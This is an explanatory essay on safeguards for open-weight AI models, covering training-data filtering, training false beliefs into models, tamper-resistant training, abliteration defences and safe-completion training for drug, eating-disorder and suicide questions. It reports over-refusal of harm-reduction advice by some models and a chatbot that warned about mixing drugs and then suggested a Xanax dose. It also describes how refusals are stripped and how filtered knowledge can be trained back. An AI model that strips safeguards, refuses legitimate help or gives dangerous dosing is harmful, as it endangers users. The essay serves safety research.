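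A safeguard can unintentionally injure people by encouraging a worse form of misuse. After Opana ER was reformulated to make it harder to misuse, people who had snorted the drug increasingly injected it instead. The FDA linked injection of the new pill to a serious blood disorder and to an outbreak of HIV and hepatitis C, and in 2017 it asked the manufacturer to stop selling the drug. *Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, an account of Canada's debate over requiring misuse-resistant pills, notes that most opioid deaths there did not involve snorting or injecting pills made for swallowing, so even a well-designed barrier would not have prevented most of them.

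### Training false beliefs into a model

A developer could try to build a similar trap into a model by training it to believe something false about a hazardous procedure. Anyone who stripped out the refusals would then get a confident answer that didn't work.

Wang, Griffin and colleagues tested a way to train false information into a model in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). They had a language model write many realistic documents that treated a false claim as true, then fine-tuned another model on them. In one experiment, they replaced a model's knowledge of hazardous subjects with false information. When they got past the model's refusals, it gave the false information.

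The case for teaching a model false details about dangerous subjects starts from the weakness of refusals, since removing a refusal exposes the knowledge behind it. If that knowledge is wrong, the attacker gains little. An attacker who doesn't know which details are false may waste time and materials, or have to check every step against another source. If the attempt fails, the intended victims benefit. Nobody has a right to accurate instructions for hurting people, so the developer doesn't wrong the attacker by withholding them.

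A harm reductionist would object that a failed attempt can still hurt people. Someone who follows false instructions for handling dangerous chemicals may cause a fire or release a toxic gas, which would also endanger neighbours and firefighters. A developer could choose errors that should make the procedure fail harmlessly, but it can't foresee how an inexperienced person will improvise when the first attempt doesn't work, and it can hardly test every variation.

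A model's false beliefs also endanger people with good reasons to ask. A cleaner may want to know which products are unsafe to mix, and a student may be trying to understand an industrial accident. After a refusal, they at least know to look elsewhere, but a plausible false answer gives them no warning.

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people ask a model about a procedure and it gives them false information. Ten of them mean harm and would together have injured 20 people, but the false information makes three-quarters of their attempts fail, which prevents 15 injuries. Another 100 people act on the answer for harmless reasons, and one in five of them has an accident that injures one person. The false information therefore causes 20 injuries, five more than it prevents. The result would be different if a single successful attack could kill thousands, so giving false information is easier to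 defend for the most catastrophic weapons than for everyday hazards.

The developer also has to decide whether to disclose the model's false beliefs. If it does, attackers will know to check the answers. If it doesn't, it deceives every user, and people who later find out that the model gives false answers about chemicals may stop trusting its genuine safety warnings, including those about medicines.

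Implanting false beliefs in a model also raises technical doubts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that training on synthetic documents often implants beliefs that behave much like real knowledge, but that beliefs contradicting basic facts about the world are brittle. A false claim about chemistry or biology has to fit with the many true things the model has learned. If the falsehood spreads to related subjects, the model becomes less useful and less safe for everyone. If it doesn't spread, the contradictions may expose it.

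Casper and colleagues report that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially change once a model has absorbed it, and that models can infer general knowledge from scattered pieces in their training data. A model might therefore keep or reconstruct the truth that the developer tried to overwrite. Someone with the weights could also train it on accurate material, give it a reliable document to work from or compare its answers with another model's. The skilled attackers who worry developers most would find these steps easiest, while a curious teenager would be least likely to think of them. Developers can avoid planting a falsehood by leaving hazardous material out of the training data, although a model that lacks the knowledge may still guess wrong.

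## Keeping dangerous abilities out of the weights

Refusals have no effect on people who use stripped copies, and those people may cause most of the harm. Data filtering can affect them because it removes hazardous material from the training data, so the model never learns it. A stripped copy of a filtered model will try to answer any question, but stripping adds no knowledge of the filtered subject.

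In the earlier example of 100 misusers, the 30 with stripped copies caused 90% of the harm, and refusals prevented only 5% of it. If the developer filters the training data instead, and the missing knowledge makes a fifth of everyone's attempts fail, filtering prevents 20% of the harm. If the most capable misusers cause half of the harm and can get the missing knowledge elsewhere, filtering still prevents 10%. These numbers are invented, and the real benefit depends on how hard it is for misusers to supply the missing knowledge.

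### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A language model acquires most of its knowledge during its initial training, and fine-tuning mostly changes how it uses that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) quotes earlier research that compares fine-tuning to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain underneath. Refusals are part of this wrapper, so someone who removes them can use the model's knowledge of viruses or chemistry without understanding either subject.

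Restoring missing knowledge requires enough accurate material on the subject to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this material could be a bigger obstacle than computing power. WMDP, a set of test questions and documents about subjects related to weapons, reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, and its contents are fairly harmless. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect and require more expert help. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need, or how good it would have to be.

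One person could still restore the filtered knowledge and post the resulting model, just as one person can remove a model's refusals for thousands of others. But fewer people are able to restore knowledge. Software can remove refusals automatically, while restoring a model's knowledge of virology takes documents about virology, and those documents don't help restore what another filter removed about explosives.

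### How a filter works

A developer first decides what the model should not know, then has to find that material among hundreds of millions of documents. Having a capable AI model read them all would cost too much, so developers usually run a cheap test on every document and a more accurate one on those it flags.

Deep Ignorance aimed to remove training documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team used a language model to list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents on such subjects, then searched the training data for those terms. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of the terms and stayed in. The remaining 8% could go to a classifier, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 examples of hazardous biology, ordinary biology and general text. The classifier scored each document, and the team removed those above a chosen threshold.

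The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips, so a company that can afford to train a large model has little reason to skip filtering because of its cost.

The greater drawback of filtering is that it removes useful text along with the hazardous text. A word such as "pathogen" appears in hospital guidance and farming news as well as in weapons research. In the final stage of training, the list of terms flagged 9.36% of documents, but the classifier labeled only 4.96% as hazardous. Filtering by the list alone would therefore have removed nearly twice as many documents, almost half of which the classifier labeled acceptable. Similarly, lowering the classifier's threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text.

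Choosing a classifier means weighing accuracy against expense. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic compared six methods for finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic scored every method except a simple search for listed names from 0 to 1, based on how much of the harmful text it found and how rarely it flagged anything else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on all the training data, so Anthropic used the small model and tried adding Sonnet as a second step.

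The two-step filter failed. A model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered text. Chen and colleagues suspect that Sonnet had scored well because the test documents were artificial, and real web pages are messier. A developer therefore has to train a model on the filtered text and test what the model knows, as well as check how well the filter sorts samples. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and could then have to start again. They also point out that the filter has to work in every language in the training data.

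Some developers still filter training text mainly for reasons other than removing dangerous abilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a new model's training text, and leaves filters tailored to individual harms for future work. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content by August 2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that it worked.

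### The Deep Ignorance experiments

The Deep Ignorance team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AISI and Oxford, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens, or word fragments, per model. The team trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text filtered with varying strictness, adding more text to replace what the filters removed.

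They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, which each have four possible answers. Random guessing should get 25%, but always picking the longest answer gets 46%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare the options.

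On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice questions they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though they kept some knowledge or ability to guess. Their general abilities did not noticeably suffer on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 subjects outside biology. The team cautions that removing so much text might affect a model in ways these standard tests miss.

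The most important test for an open-weight model is whether it stays ignorant of dangerous material when someone trains it further. Researchers trained the filtered models on hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, where a step is one adjustment of the weights after a batch of examples. The models resisted learning the material throughout, and held out more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards that developers can add after training.

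Those later safeguards used circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous requests disrupt its internal processing. The two approaches had different weaknesses.

| Situation | Data filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers from memory | Better on the harder test | Slightly better on multiple choice |
| Someone fine-tunes it on ordinary text | Knowledge stays missing | Protection quickly disappears |
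| Someone trains it on hazardous biology | Resists for up to 10,000 steps | Fails far sooner |
| Someone gives it a document containing the answer | Fails | Holds |
| Someone does both of the last two | Fails | Fails |

The result for ordinary text is especially useful for harm reduction, because routine fine-tuning can accidentally weaken refusals. In the experiment, fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not increase their knowledge of hazardous biology. An honest programmer doesn't have to know about this safeguard or do anything to keep it.

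For a determined attacker, 10,000 training steps is a modest obstacle. The test took about 17 hours on two chips and used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more at little extra cost, so they put more weight on the difficulty of finding good material. The team already had a collection of documents, so its figure measures how long a filtered model holds out once an attacker has found suitable material.

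The models were also small and weak by the standards of their time. A larger model might infer more of what the filter removed by using the text that remains, and it might learn faster from whatever an attacker gives it. The tests covered factual knowledge related to weapons, not the ability to make one.

### Weaker and stronger filters

Anthropic's filter had a much smaller effect, lowering a medium-sized model's score on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance was again 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third of its measurable knowledge. Scores on code, prose and general knowledge did not drop significantly, while results in mathematics were too noisy to interpret at some settings.

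A one-third reduction is modest, but Chen and colleagues chose their filter setting because it did not measurably harm the model's other abilities. The Deep Ignorance team instead chose to remove too much rather than too little. A developer could filter more strictly than Anthropic did if it were willing to give up some harmless knowledge of chemistry and biology, which suffered first when the filter became too strict. Anthropic's team did not try to train the dangerous knowledge back in, so its experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last.

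In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) looked for a way to filter training data while losing less useful text. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention food poisoning in one sentence, and a filter that works on whole documents must either keep that sentence or discard the article. Their filter hides individual tokens and lets the model learn from the rest. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping the rest of biology.

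The method worked better than removing whole documents. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model's grasp of medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth when whole documents were removed. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. They got slightly worse at biology, and other subjects were unaffected.

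The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because the largest model in this study had only 1.8 billion weights. It is less clear how well the effect withstands retraining. Larger filtered models needed less retraining to catch up, as a proportion of their original training. The advantage over safeguards added later also depended on the type of filter. A model trained with hidden tokens needed 13 times as much text to catch up in medical ability as a model that had undergone unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. A model trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much text as the unlearned model. Deep Ignorance had found more than a tenfold advantage for removing documents. The studies used different subjects, models and safeguards, so a developer shouldn't assume that every filter will last as long as the best one.

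The filtered models in the medical experiment also rarely said that they didn't know something. One explained that bone cysts were a type of bacteria, and another told a person with dry lips that the dryness could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. So many people ask about their health that, for a real model, the harm from such answers would far outweigh any benefit of filtering. Filtering is best suited to subjects that few people need and where the model's mistakes would rarely hurt them.

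A developer can reduce this problem by training the model to decline questions about the missing subject. This can work even if the model never learned about the danger. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens hidden learned to refuse medical questions at twice the rate of an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. They suspect that the model only has to detect that the subject is unfamiliar. Models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, which would give users a reason to look for a copy without the safeguards.

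### Where filtering has fallen short

The most prominent open-weight model with a filter on biology training data is gpt-oss, and the filter seems to have achieved little. OpenAI's researchers examined it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), which Casper and colleagues cite as finding the filtering ineffective. Casper and colleagues infer that success depends on the details of the filter, but they can't say which details, because model cards often omit how much data a company removed and how much computation it used to find it.

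One possible explanation is that gpt-oss could look up what the filter had removed, since Wallace and colleagues trained it to use a web browser in their biology tests.

Deep Ignorance measured this effect with 1,000 new questions about biology papers, asked with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary because they could still understand and apply facts missing from their training. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the summary, so the team recommends combining it with filtering. However, neither method, alone or combined with the other, held up when the models were both trained further and given a document to read.

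O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find dangerous information with a search engine, so can the user, and the model then adds little. This argument works well for facts that someone only has to look up. It is weaker for technical material, which the model could explain to someone who wouldn't otherwise understand it. Filtering therefore protects best where the information is both hard to find and necessary for causing harm.

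Filtering also does little to change a model's attitudes. Researchers have trained models on text without insults, hatred and other toxic language, and then trained them to refuse harmful requests. Some of these models were easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained on the toxic text. *Deep Ignorance* tested one such group of models and found that filtering did not consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning either.

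The team's explanation is that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon, and those facts come from a small number of documents. It can put together an insult from ordinary words, though, and may recognise abuse better if it has read some. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

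A filter can also cover too narrow a subject. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards, whereas filtering out whole fields has. A model that knows the surrounding science may be able to fill a small gap in its knowledge, but a wider gap will affect more honest students and researchers.

### Hacking skills and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Deciding whether to keep an ability out of the weights is hardest when its good and bad uses overlap. Defenders of a computer system look for the same flaws as attackers, and much of the skill either needs is ordinary programming.

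In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model whose hacking ability it had deliberately reduced. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed this ability growing during training without anyone trying to teach it. The company traced it to security material in the general text used in a middle stage of training and in the practice tasks the model later learned from by trial and error. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the general coding material.

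Moonshot also trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts to its hacking skills, allowing a direct comparison that is rare for a leading model. Each version tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, with three attempts at each task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
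| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over Kimi K3. The released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3. Most of the improvement seems to have come with better programming in general, which no developer would want to remove.

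Moonshot also began filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made the new model by training Kimi K3 further, so the filtering couldn't remove anything Kimi K3 had already learned. Filtering from the beginning might do more, though Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence at all.

The case for the cuts is stronger if we judge them by marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do. Moonshot said it did not want its open models to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The new model would have beaten DeepSeek's on this test without the cuts, but scored slightly lower with them, so a criminal choosing between the two on hacking ability alone would have no reason to prefer Moonshot's. This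 standard is reasonable for a single release but gives less protection over time, because each company can release a model almost as capable as its rivals' latest, and the rivals keep improving.

The scores also measure the model before anyone else has trained it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a home computer, so people who run the new model on their own hardware will tend to have money and expertise. They are also the people best able to train it further on security. Security material is much easier to find than material on biological weapons, because defenders publish a great deal of it.

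Moonshot argues that open models help organisations check their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A model that fails twice as many tasks will presumably miss some flaws that defenders want to find. A developer therefore can't count the whole fall in the score as a benefit for a skill that defenders also use.

### Image models

Developers of image models filter their training data mainly to keep out sexual images, especially images of child sexual abuse. Removing only the illegal images is not enough, because a model can combine things it has learned separately. A model trained on both pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to produce abuse images even if its training data contained none. Leaving out all sexual images is therefore safer.

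Stability AI took this approach with Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image model that it released in November 2022. Its filter was so strict that it also removed many ordinary pictures of people, and the company loosened it for the next version a few weeks later. Earlier versions remained available, so anyone who disliked the filtering could keep using them.

Scarce training material may protect a biology filter, but it gives less protection to a filter on sexual images, because pornography is plentiful and adding it to a model takes no scientific knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Filtering still helps, because a model that can't produce such images when first downloaded won't produce them by accident, or for a person who acts on impulse or lacks the skill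 to modify it. But once somebody has posted a modified version, the main barrier left is the willingness of hosting sites to take it down.

### Tamper-resistant training

A developer that has already trained its model on hazardous material can't filter that material out without retraining from scratch. It can instead try to suppress the knowledge in a way that lasts. Tamper-resistant training aims to produce a model that stays safe when someone else continues its training, or at least takes substantial resources to make unsafe.

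Most methods disrupt the model's internal activity on hazardous text while preserving its activity on ordinary text, so that the model remains useful. Unlearning methods may push activity on hazardous text towards random noise, while circuit breaking pushes it in a direction unrelated to the original. Some methods also simulate an attacker during training. They interfere with the model in ways that tend to bring back the hazardous behaviour, then adjust the weights so that the interference no longer works.

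The inventors of these methods have sometimes reported impressive results. The makers of TAR, a 2024 method that uses a simulated attacker, said its safeguards survived thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Outside testers have found much less durability. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed this work and concluded that people can consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps, and often far fewer. Two teams that tested TAR found that it withstood fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

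The gap arises partly because a test covers only the kinds of tampering its designers try, and a real attacker can try others. A more basic problem is that these methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights and block the model's access to it. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering experiments, argues that suppressing knowledge this way is a plausible safeguard only when all access to the model goes through services the developer monitors.

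Newer work has made some progress on the narrower problem of protecting refusals. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) tested a defence against abliteration, a common way of removing refusals. It scored how strongly a model still refused after an attempt to remove them, with higher scores meaning more refusal.

| | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | Gemma 2, 9 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
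| Refusal score before any attempt, no defence | 10.0 | 7.1 |
| After an attempt, no defence | 5.7 | −16.0 |
| After an attempt, with the defence | 7.8 | −1.3 |
| Change in general knowledge score from the defence | −0.4 points | −4.9 points |
| Change in mathematics score from the defence | −1.4 points | −22.6 points |

On Llama, the defence restored about half of the lost refusal with almost no loss of performance. On Gemma it restored more, but the model still refused far less than before the attack, and its score on school mathematics fell from 56% to 34%. Few people would choose the defended Gemma over the undefended one. The study also tested only one kind of attack, so it doesn't show how well the defence would work against fine-tuning.

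Developers can combine filtering with these later methods. Deep Ignorance added circuit breaking to its filtered models, which made them harder to manipulate through prompts and less able to use a hazardous document. Circuit breaking improved their resistance to further training slightly, if at all. Training the filtered models on false information about biology gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often increased their scores on the hazardous questions.

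Filtering and circuit breaking complement each other, because filtering limits the knowledge stored in a model's weights, while circuit breaking limits what the model does with information that someone gives it. A developer that can implement only one should generally prefer filtering for a dangerous scientific field, because filtering survives ordinary fine-tuning and circuit breaking does not.

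Data filtering and protections for a model's refusals both have to be in place before the first release. Truong notes that protecting refusals is useless if an attacker can get the original, unprotected weights. Replacing a model that already has dangerous abilities with a filtered one is also useless if an attacker can get the original.

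## Answering risky requests more safely

Data filtering doesn't suit subjects such as drugs, eating disorders and suicide, because facts that could hurt someone could often protect them too. For example, a model can't warn anyone about dangerous drug combinations if that information was filtered out of its training data. A developer can instead train the model to leave out whatever would do serious harm and to give information that makes the situation safer.

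### Judging the answer instead of the request

Refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and either answer in full or decline. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, OpenAI's Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily wording can change that decision. They gave o3, a model trained to refuse, two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

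Their alternative, safe-completion training, evaluates the model's answer. The model first learns from examples to choose among three kinds of response. It answers harmless questions directly. If full details would be risky, it gives general guidance without them. If it can't safely give even partial help, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests something else.

The model then practises on many requests, and other models score each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. Multiplying the two scores gives the reward:

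**Reward = helpfulness × safety**

In an example with invented scores, a full answer to a dangerous question gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal gets 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so its reward is 0.1. An answer that explains the danger but omits the risky details gets 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. Its reward is 0.6, the highest of the three, so the model learns to give this kind of answer.

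Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training, one of them with safe completions, and tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on requests that could have a good or bad purpose, and about as safe as the other model on the rest. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained with safe completions. Human reviewers judged both pairs of models on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

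| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which its answer was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The safe-completion models' unsafe answers were also less harmful. On questions related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

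The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 Thinking and o3, because GPT-5 Thinking is more capable than o3 and differs from it in many other ways. On openly malicious requests about illegal activity, the safe-completion model in the matched pair was slightly less safe than its counterpart. Its largest gain in helpfulness, more than one point on a four-point scale, came on malicious requests, but a flat refusal gets the lowest mark on that scale by definition. The human comparison avoids this problem because reviewers could prefer a refusal. None of these tests measured what people did after reading the answers.

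### One question, three answers

Suppose someone has been drinking, can't sleep and asks a model whether they can take a Xanax. Xanax is a sedative that slows breathing, as alcohol does, and taking the two together can kill.

Suppose someone asks a model at one in the morning about a pill they are thinking of taking. A model that refuses to discuss drug use will suggest seeing a doctor. The person probably can't see one at that hour, so they may take the pill without knowing the danger or look for an answer on a forum.

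A model that simply complies will suggest a dose, and perhaps how long to wait after the last drink. It may add a warning, but giving a dose makes the combination seem manageable. The model doesn't know how much the person has drunk, what else they have taken or what is really in the pill.

A harm-reducing answer starts by advising the person not to take the pill tonight and explains why. It gives no dose, because the model can't identify a safe one. It asks whether they have already taken any, or have taken an opioid painkiller, which makes the combination more dangerous. It then lists the signs of an emergency, which are being very hard to wake, slow or irregular breathing, and lips turning blue or grey. Anyone who sees any of these signs should call an ambulance immediately, lay the person on their side and stay with them. Pills bought illegally may contain an opioid, so naloxone is worth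 giving if it's available, although it won't reverse the effects of alcohol or Xanax. For someone who has taken both alcohol and the pill but has none of these signs, the answer gives the number of a poison helpline. If the person takes Xanax every day, it also advises them not to stop suddenly, because that can cause seizures, and to talk to whoever prescribes it.

This answer could backfire if it made people feel safe enough to mix the two. If it cuts the harm per use by a quarter, mixing would have to increase by a third to cancel the benefit, according to the break-even condition. That seems unlikely for an answer that begins by advising against mixing them.

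Mistakes are a bigger worry. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* (Moëll and Sand Aronsson, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks a chatbot whether two medicines interact. The chatbot could miss a rare interaction and falsely reassure the doctor. A model should therefore never tell someone that a combination is safe just because it knows of no problem.

### Chatbots' advice about drugs

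*Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (Choo, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested advice on injecting drugs, a topic closer to the needle exchange. Some people crush tablets and inject them, and a small filter can remove particles and bacteria first. The researchers asked four models 12 questions about these filters, injecting problems and local services in the Australian state of Victoria, then scored the answers against the advice of harm reduction services.

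Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87% and ChatGPT-4o 77%. The two open-weight models scored far lower, with a version of DeepSeek R1 at 22% and Llama 4 at 18%. Both refused to explain how to use a filter. DeepSeek's model also discouraged filters as unsafe, so a user who followed that advice would lose a protection against infection. ChatGPT mistakenly recommended a syringe too small for many tablets. The team collected these answers in July 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a cautious-sounding answer can increase harm.

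Newer models are not necessarily safer. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5, two of its successors and Ash, a chatbot for mental health support, on questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The table gives the share of answers classed as harmful.

| Model | Self-harm and suicide | Eating disorders | Drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12% | 18% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 58% | 54% |
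| GPT-5.2 | 29% | 54% | 45% |
| Ash | 0.4% | 8.4% | 9.9% |

The test counted any content that might enable harm. OpenAI's policy uses a different standard, so these figures don't contradict the company's own. But the jump in these figures from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 means a developer can't assume a good result will carry over to the next version.

### Eating disorders and suicide

The case for refusing is stronger for eating disorders. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) gave three small open-weight models 11,712 prompts about food. Each prompt signalled an eating disorder, asked for a restrictive diet, did both, or did neither. A clinician on the team who specialises in eating disorders rated 268 of the answers and judged only 44.7% of them safe. When a prompt signalled an eating disorder but asked an ordinary question about food, 91% of the advice from Qwen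 2.5 was unsafe. The clinician rated every full refusal as safe.

A few of the answers opened with a warning or a suggestion to see a specialist and then gave the diet advice anyway. A reader or a developer's automatic test could misclassify such an answer as harm-reducing.

These results show that refusing is better than giving careless advice, but the study didn't test whether it is better than a well-designed safer answer. A safe refusal can still leave someone without help, and the clinicians the team consulted cautioned that a response needs empathy as well as safety. A better answer might leave out calories, weights and food rules, acknowledge that eating can feel frightening, and help the person decide whom to contact.

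A bare refusal fails someone who is thinking about suicide. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. Each conversation came with a list of criteria for a good reply, weighted by importance. The median model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria and the best met 88.4%. The median score was 94.5% for avoiding harmful content but only 46% for calming the situation.

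In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one recommended step for getting the person help. In a sample of 200 of these incomplete responses, 94.5% still offered some route to human help. Longer replies tended to score higher, which may exaggerate the differences between models.

Open-weight models have done badly on such tests. Llama 4 Maverick came last in DistressBench with 41.2%, largely because it often failed to recognise that someone was in crisis. Its smaller relative, Llama 4 Scout, gave a larger share of inappropriate answers than the other four models in *Between Help and Harm* (2025).

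Developers can improve on this. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed supportive refusals for requests about suicide, drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. Each refusal declines kindly, suggests a small step that might calm the person, refers them to a service and ends with encouragement. The team tried to get Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to respond this way using either a long system prompt or fine-tuning on about 7,000 examples.

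| Measure on 500 test requests | Original model | With the system prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that refer the person to a service | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Relevance to the person's situation, out of 5 | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall score, out of 100 | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

The fine-tuned model learned the template better than it learned to judge how to use it. It treated some factual questions as crises and sometimes responded to victims or witnesses of violence as if they were planning it. On a separate test of 200 unsafe requests, most of them outside its five subjects, it refused 17%, while the original model refused 59%. The scores in the table come from an AI judge, which agreed moderately with two human raters. Barmina and colleagues also note that they have no evidence on whether these replies help people.

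The system prompt worked better than fine-tuning, but it isn't part of the weights that an open-weight developer releases. The person running the model can leave the prompt out and may never have seen it. Fine-tuning builds the behaviour into every copy of the model, though in a cruder form.

### Pharmacists' duties and clinical limits

US courts have long had to decide what pharmacists owe customers who are about to take a dangerous drug. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), a pharmacy's computer showed an alert that a customer was allergic to the painkiller she had been prescribed. The pharmacist overrode the alert, and the customer had a reaction. The Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy with this kind of information must warn the patient or the doctor.

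Other cases went further. In *Hooks SuperX v. McLaughlin* (1994), Indiana's Supreme Court held that pharmacists must stop refilling a customer's prescription for a dangerous drug when the customer is using up the drug unreasonably fast. In *Cottam v. CVS Pharmacy* (2002), the highest court in Massachusetts held that a pharmacy that chooses to give information about a drug must make that information complete and accurate. CVS had handed out a short list of side effects that omitted a serious one.

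Some lawyers argue that AI companies should have similar duties. A chatbot would have to warn people about dangers it can identify from what they tell it, refuse clearly dangerous requests, and give complete warnings once it starts to advise. The duty to warn suits open-weight models because it requires no monitoring. If someone says they have taken one drug and are considering another, a model on their own laptop can warn them without anyone else finding out.

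The death of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student in California, shows why a warning isn't enough if the model helps anyway. Filter's *Harm Reduction Without Humans?* reports that ChatGPT refused Nelson's first question about drugs in 2023, but that its answers became more specific and sometimes encouraging over the next 18 months. In May 2025 Nelson died of an overdose involving alcohol, Xanax and kratom, a plant-based drug, hours after discussing the combination with ChatGPT. The chatbot had warned that mixing kratom and Xanax was dangerous and then suggested a dose of Xanax. Nelson's parents sued OpenAI in 2026.

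Doctors in the United States can't prescribe drugs such as heroin, but they can advise patients who use them on how to reduce the risks. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI* proposes a similar rule for chatbots, which could explain how to test a drug for fentanyl but not how to make methamphetamine. According to the paper, no court has yet decided what standard of care applies to a chatbot. The share of AI responses with medical disclaimers fell from 26% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025.

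The comparison with pharmacists and doctors has limits. A pharmacist can lose their licence, can question a customer who seems confused and can phone the doctor. Brenda Curtis, a researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, co-wrote a 2024 study in which clinicians often rated chatbots' answers about drug use as warm and high-quality. But some of those answers were dangerous, including support for detoxing at home when medical supervision was essential, wrong helpline numbers and poor responses to suicidal thoughts. Curtis told Filter that chatbots should not give detox guidance or recommend medication on their own, and that clinicians should validate them before people rely on them in high-stakes situations.

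Drugbot, a chatbot from the British charity Cranstoun and the company Substancy, follows much of this advice. It doesn't discuss buying or making drugs or give independent detox guidance, and it directs people to human support if they mention signs of overdose risk, wounds or injecting for the first time.

Curtis and the lawyers both want chatbots to refer people to services and not to set anyone's dose. They disagree only about how accurate a model must be before it answers at all. That depends on where people turn after a chatbot refuses a question about drugs, which nobody seems to have measured.

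An open-weight developer should lean towards stricter limits on what a model says about doses and detox plans, because it can't correct mistakes in copies people have already downloaded. Danger signs and the advice to call an ambulance are safer to include, since they rarely change. Details of local services are riskier because they change and models can get them wrong. Choo and colleagues found that Llama 4 sent people in two regional towns to services in Melbourne. A downloaded model should therefore give a few stable national contacts and tell people to check them.

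### What safer answers add to an open-weight model

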